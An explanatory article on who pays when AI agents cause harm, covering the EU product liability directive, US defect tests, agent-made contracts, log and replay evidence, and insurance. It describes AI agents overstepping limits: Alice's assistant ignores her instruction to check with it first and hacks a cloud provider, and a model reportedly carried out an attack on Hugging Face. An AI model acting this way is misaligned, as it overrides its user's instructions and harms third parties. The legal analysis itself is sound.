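Alice asks her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the cloud company's servers. The company loses money, and strangers' documents become public. Some of those strangers then lose money to identity thieves.

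The group thought everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail. One alternative is strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness. Some members compared the agent to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had to pay because the water was a dangerous thing that had escaped. Other members were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous in this sense.

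Supporters of strict liability said that victims would no longer have to trace a fault through training, software and instructions. The more serious objection from opponents was that harm from a general-purpose agent has no clear limit, so companies might stay out of the market. In response, the group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, to consumer products or to a maximum sum. Opponents also objected that careful companies would be treated the same as careless ones. This objection is weak, because a company that pays for every harm still saves money by preventing some. In the earlier example, a $400,000 precaution prevented $2.5 million of harm, so a strictly liable developer would want to take it.

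### Defective software in EU law

Product liability is already a form of strict liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, however careful they were. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells another firm's agent under its own name, or if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original developer's control and then supplies it. The directive excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

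A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable uses and whether the product can keep learning after sale. According to the explanatory recitals in the final pre-signature text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe.

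An agent that occasionally fails is not automatically defective. In the earlier example of a hospital agent that wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, a court would have to decide how safe the public expects such an agent to be. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. A safer new version would not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, updates or a lack of safety updates within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can supply updates. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers will therefore seldom be able to blame a later change. A large enough update, or continued learning, can also make the agent a new product in law, which restarts the ten-year limit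 on claims.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim. The table applies its rules to several examples.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies because a hospital's agent gave the case a low priority | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| An agent permanently deletes a family's photos | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| An agent commits its user to an expensive sponsorship | No, because the loss is purely financial |
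| Agents break into a company's servers | No, because the victim is a company |
| Leaked documents lead to identity theft | Probably not, because a leak does not destroy data and the loss is financial |

The victims in Alice's case would probably not recover their losses under the directive, though they might have claims under data protection or national law. Contracts often make the customer bear financial losses, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses from an AI agent. The directive overrides contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but only for the kinds of damage it covers.

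The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules, while centre-right members think the existing AI Act is enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development, which would fill a gap because product liability generally begins when a company puts a product on the market or into use. Such a law could matter in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

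### What the victim has to prove in Europe

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In the hospital example, the developer and the hospital would hold most of the evidence. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile information in a form the family can understand.

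The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a legal requirement to keep logs.
- The agent obviously malfunctioned during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

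If the agent is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the family shows that they are likely. The European Union's recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and add that a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

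The developer can rebut all these presumptions. It might show, for instance, that the hospital entered the wrong diagnosis and that the agent handled the entry correctly. The rules therefore help most when a victim has some evidence of a defect but cannot identify its technical cause.

### Defects that nobody could discover

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company knew, including knowledge from the period when the company still controlled the product.

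An unpredictable act can result from a discoverable defect. If the hospital's agent makes a dangerous error in one of every 20,000 decisions, a developer that tested it on 60,000 realistic decisions would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. A developer that tested only 1,000 could hardly argue that nobody could have found the problem. The defence would be stronger if the error appeared only in a situation that no expert had thought to test. As researchers publish more about how agents fail, fewer such situations will remain.

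Countries can keep existing laws that remove this defence, or remove it for specific kinds of product if doing so serves the public interest. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. The same defective agent could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

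### Which products and countries the new rules cover

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text gave a slightly different start date, which the EU corrected in May. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial update may bring an older agent under the new rules.

Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October and that it takes effect on December 9. That makes at least four countries. The delays matter because victims generally cannot rely directly on an EU directive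 against a private company.

### Is a bad training run a manufacturing defect?

American law has different tests for different defects. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A bottle with a hidden crack is an example. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. If every bottle of the same type bursts in warm weather, the design is probably at fault. Courts in some states also consider whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

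The difference matters because the design test is close to negligence, so a careful company is clearly liable only under the manufacturing test. American courts also have not settled how far product liability covers software, although in *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims about a chatbot app to proceed.

Suppose most training runs from one recipe produce agents that commit one harmful act in 20,000 tasks, but a developer releases an agent from an unlucky run that commits one in 2,000. Every customer gets an identical copy. Courts have not settled which test for liability applies, so the arguments here are analysis rather than established law.

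On one view, the training recipe is the design and each training run manufactures one agent. An agent from an unlucky run differs from what the recipe normally produces, like a cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. But the recipe does not specify a failure rate. About half of all agents will be worse than the typical one, so a court would need to decide how much worse an agent must be to count as defective.

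On the other view, the agent itself is the design, because the developer chose it and copied it. The claimant would then need to show a reasonable alternative, which could be an agent from another training run with the same recipe. If an agent does a million tasks a year and each harmful act causes a loss of $50,000, the released agent would cause $25 million of harm a year and a typical one $2.5 million. Another training run would be a reasonable alternative if it cost much less than the $22.5 million difference and tests could identify the safer agent. Tests usually could, because in 10,000 test tasks the released agent would commit an average of five harmful acts and a typical one 0.5.

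The design test seems to fit better when the developer could have found the fault and picked another agent, and the manufacturing test when reasonable testing would have missed the fault because it arose only by chance during training. Under either test, the claimant needs to know how other training runs turned out. If the agents from those runs have the same fault, the training recipe caused it. If the developer trained only one agent, there are no other runs to compare, and repeating all the training may cost too much.

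Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make even a careful developer liable for it. This does not settle whether the developer would be liable for an unlucky training run, because an unlucky seed may affect only one agent, while bad data can affect every agent trained on it.

The EU directive avoids this problem because it applies the same test to every defect. Its recitals also allow a court to find a product defective because it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. Proof that one copy of an agent is defective should therefore apply to every copy of the same version. It would be much weaker evidence about an agent from another training run.

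### When an agent makes promises or contracts

People who lose only money may do better under contract law or the rules on false statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that travellers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

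The tribunal did find Air Canada careless, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. But the customer did not have to explain why the chatbot had made the mistake. If other courts required as little proof, companies would in practice be liable for most of their chatbots' false statements. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

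In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered contracts made between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut off its access to outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. Quoine argued that a contract is not binding if one side made a mistake and the other knew about it.

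Programs do not know things in the legal sense, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. As IMDA explains, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. The programmer did not know of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have thought the trades resulted from a serious error.

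The majority's approach works for a program whose rules a person has written. B2C2's programmer chose in advance the price the program would quote when market data was missing. Nobody chooses each price for a trained agent. The developer trains the agent and the user instructs it, but perhaps neither has considered the situation in which it makes a contract.

The court described B2C2's program as deterministic, and IMDA's paper expresses doubt that the court's reasoning applies to agents that are not. Removing the randomness from a trained agent would not solve the problem, because nobody would have written its rules or considered what they would produce. The dissenting judge's test avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind when the program was written, but it would make traders less certain that a deal is final. It would also help only when an error is obvious,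 such as a price 250 times too high. If an agent paid 20% too much, the contract would usually still bind its user.

### Should an agent count as an employee?

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Herbosch cites, has proposed a similar model for companies that use AI.

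The hospital example shows why this might be fair. If a human scheduler carelessly gave the heart patient a low priority, the hospital would have to pay. If it could avoid paying by replacing the scheduler with an agent, patients would lose protection and the hospital would have an extra reason to automate. The hospital also benefits from the agent's work and chooses its tasks.

One objection is that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an agent cannot commit one because it is not a person. A court could ask whether the act would have been careless if a human had done it. This test would work for a scheduling error, but less well for acts that no human would attempt, such as making thousands of small changes in a second.

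The comparison also leaves out the developer. An employer can retrain or discipline a person, but a hospital usually cannot change a model's weights. Users such as Alice, who has one assistant and no insurance against its hacking, are even less able to pay. Employers are also not usually liable for acts unrelated to the job, but this limit would seldom protect an agent's user because nearly everything an agent does serves some task.

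Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people who may not know that others are using it, such as hospital patients. Employer-style liability is most convincing when the harm falls on the second group, because they did not choose the agent and cannot supervise it.

IMDA's group briefly discussed the law of agency, under which a person is bound by what an authorised representative does, but focused on contract and negligence. Its members noted that courts can treat an AI agent's act as its user's own if the agent follows instructions. Cases where the agent departs from its instructions are harder. The group also considered requiring one company to pay the victim first and letting it then recover money from the others. This would spare the patient's family a technical dispute between the hospital and the developer, who would still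 need to resolve it.

### What logs and replays can show

Any of these claims may turn on what the agent did and why. Each kind of evidence answers only part of that question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A complete log | The instructions, tool results and actions, in order | Why the agent acted as it did |
| The agent's written reasoning | Considerations that may have affected the act | Whether they really did |
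| A preserved copy of the model | How often this version acts the same way again | How other versions or training runs would act |
| Repeated replays with one change | Whether an instruction or safeguard affects the act | Whether the agent was safe enough |

A single replay shows very little. If an agent has a 20% chance of repeating a harmful act in the same situation, the act will not appear in a single replay 80% of the time. In fourteen replays, there is about a 95% chance that it will appear at least once. A rare act may not recur even in 100 replays, so failing to reproduce it does not prove that the log is false.

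If the developer saved every input and random choice and used calculations that do not depend on the server's load, a replay could reproduce the act exactly. This would help to show that the log is genuine, but estimating how likely the act was would take many replays with different seeds.

To examine a possible cause, investigators can replay the task with and without it. Let p₁ be the rate of the harmful act with the suspected cause and p₀ the rate without it. If nothing else differs, the probability that the act would not have happened without the cause is at least

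1 − p₀ / p₁.

Claimants in civil cases usually have to show that the suspected cause was more likely than not the real one. If the only evidence is how often the act occurs with and without that cause, the cause must more than double the rate. Some American courts have used the same threshold in cases about toxic chemicals. Herbosch compares causation in AI cases to medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient.

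In replays of Claude Mythos 5, for example, the model continued its attack in all 25 attempts without an explicit ban and in 3 of 25 with one. The formula gives 1 − 0.12, or 88%, and the figure would still be above 60% after allowing for the small samples. A court could reasonably conclude that an explicit ban would probably have stopped the attack, but it would still have to decide who, if anyone, should have given the ban. The replays also used simulated tool results, so a defendant could argue that the model would have acted differently with real ones.

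In Alice's case, the agent's written reasoning suggests that it knew about her instruction and set it aside. If so, better wording might not have helped. However, IMDA's paper warns that written reasoning is not always an accurate account of how a model reached a decision. Investigators could test whether the wording mattered by replaying the night with stronger instructions. They could also restart the agent from different points in the log to find out when the hack became likely.

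These tests need the original model, which OpenAI had already withdrawn by the time METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. A newer version is a poor substitute. For example, Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code in the simulated exercises, so replays with it would have made Mythos 5's behaviour look almost impossible.

Old models are easy to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Investigators would also need the software, settings and tools that went with it. The European Union's directive gives victims three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and developers often replace models well before then. But disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant still has, and the directive doesn't explicitly require developers to keep old models. A developer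 that deleted a version before anyone complained might have nothing to disclose.

Replays also cannot show whether a failure rate amounts to a defect. They might show that an agent makes a dangerous error in 2% of similar cases, but a court must compare that rate with the safety people are entitled to expect. Members of IMDA's group disagreed about how hard such cases are to prove. Some thought courts could adapt gradually, while others thought AI was very different from earlier technology.

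### Correlated failures and insurance

Insurance can pay victims without bankrupting the company responsible. To set a price, an insurer needs to estimate the average cost of claims and how much worse a bad year could be.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies that each give an agent 50,000 tasks a year. If agents commit one harmful act per 20,000 tasks on average, and each act causes a $50,000 loss, the insurer should expect $12.5 million in claims a year. If the acts are independent, the standard deviation is only about $0.8 million.

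Now suppose each agent has a 10% chance of receiving a faulty update that makes it fail ten times as often for the whole year. Expected claims rise to about $24 million. If the companies use 100 different agents with independent updates, the standard deviation of total claims is about $3.5 million. If they all use the same agent, it is about $34 million, because the faulty update reaches all of them at once. Insuring more users of that agent would not spread the risk. The insurer would need to hold more money in reserve and charge for it, or limit what it pays for failures of any one model.

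Uncertainty about the failure rate also raises prices. After 1,000 test tasks without a harmful act, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, 60 times the rate assumed in this example. Expected claims from one company could then be as high as $7.5 million, rather than $125,000. More tests would narrow the range, but only for the version and kind of work tested. An insurer might therefore cover only versions it has approved, or require the customer to report major updates.

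Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product, cyber and technology policies match the wider liability under the EU directive. The directive prevents countries from capping a manufacturer's liability, so a manufacturer can owe more than its insurer will pay. If the manufacturer cannot pay the rest, the victim may not be fully compensated. For such cases, the directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money.
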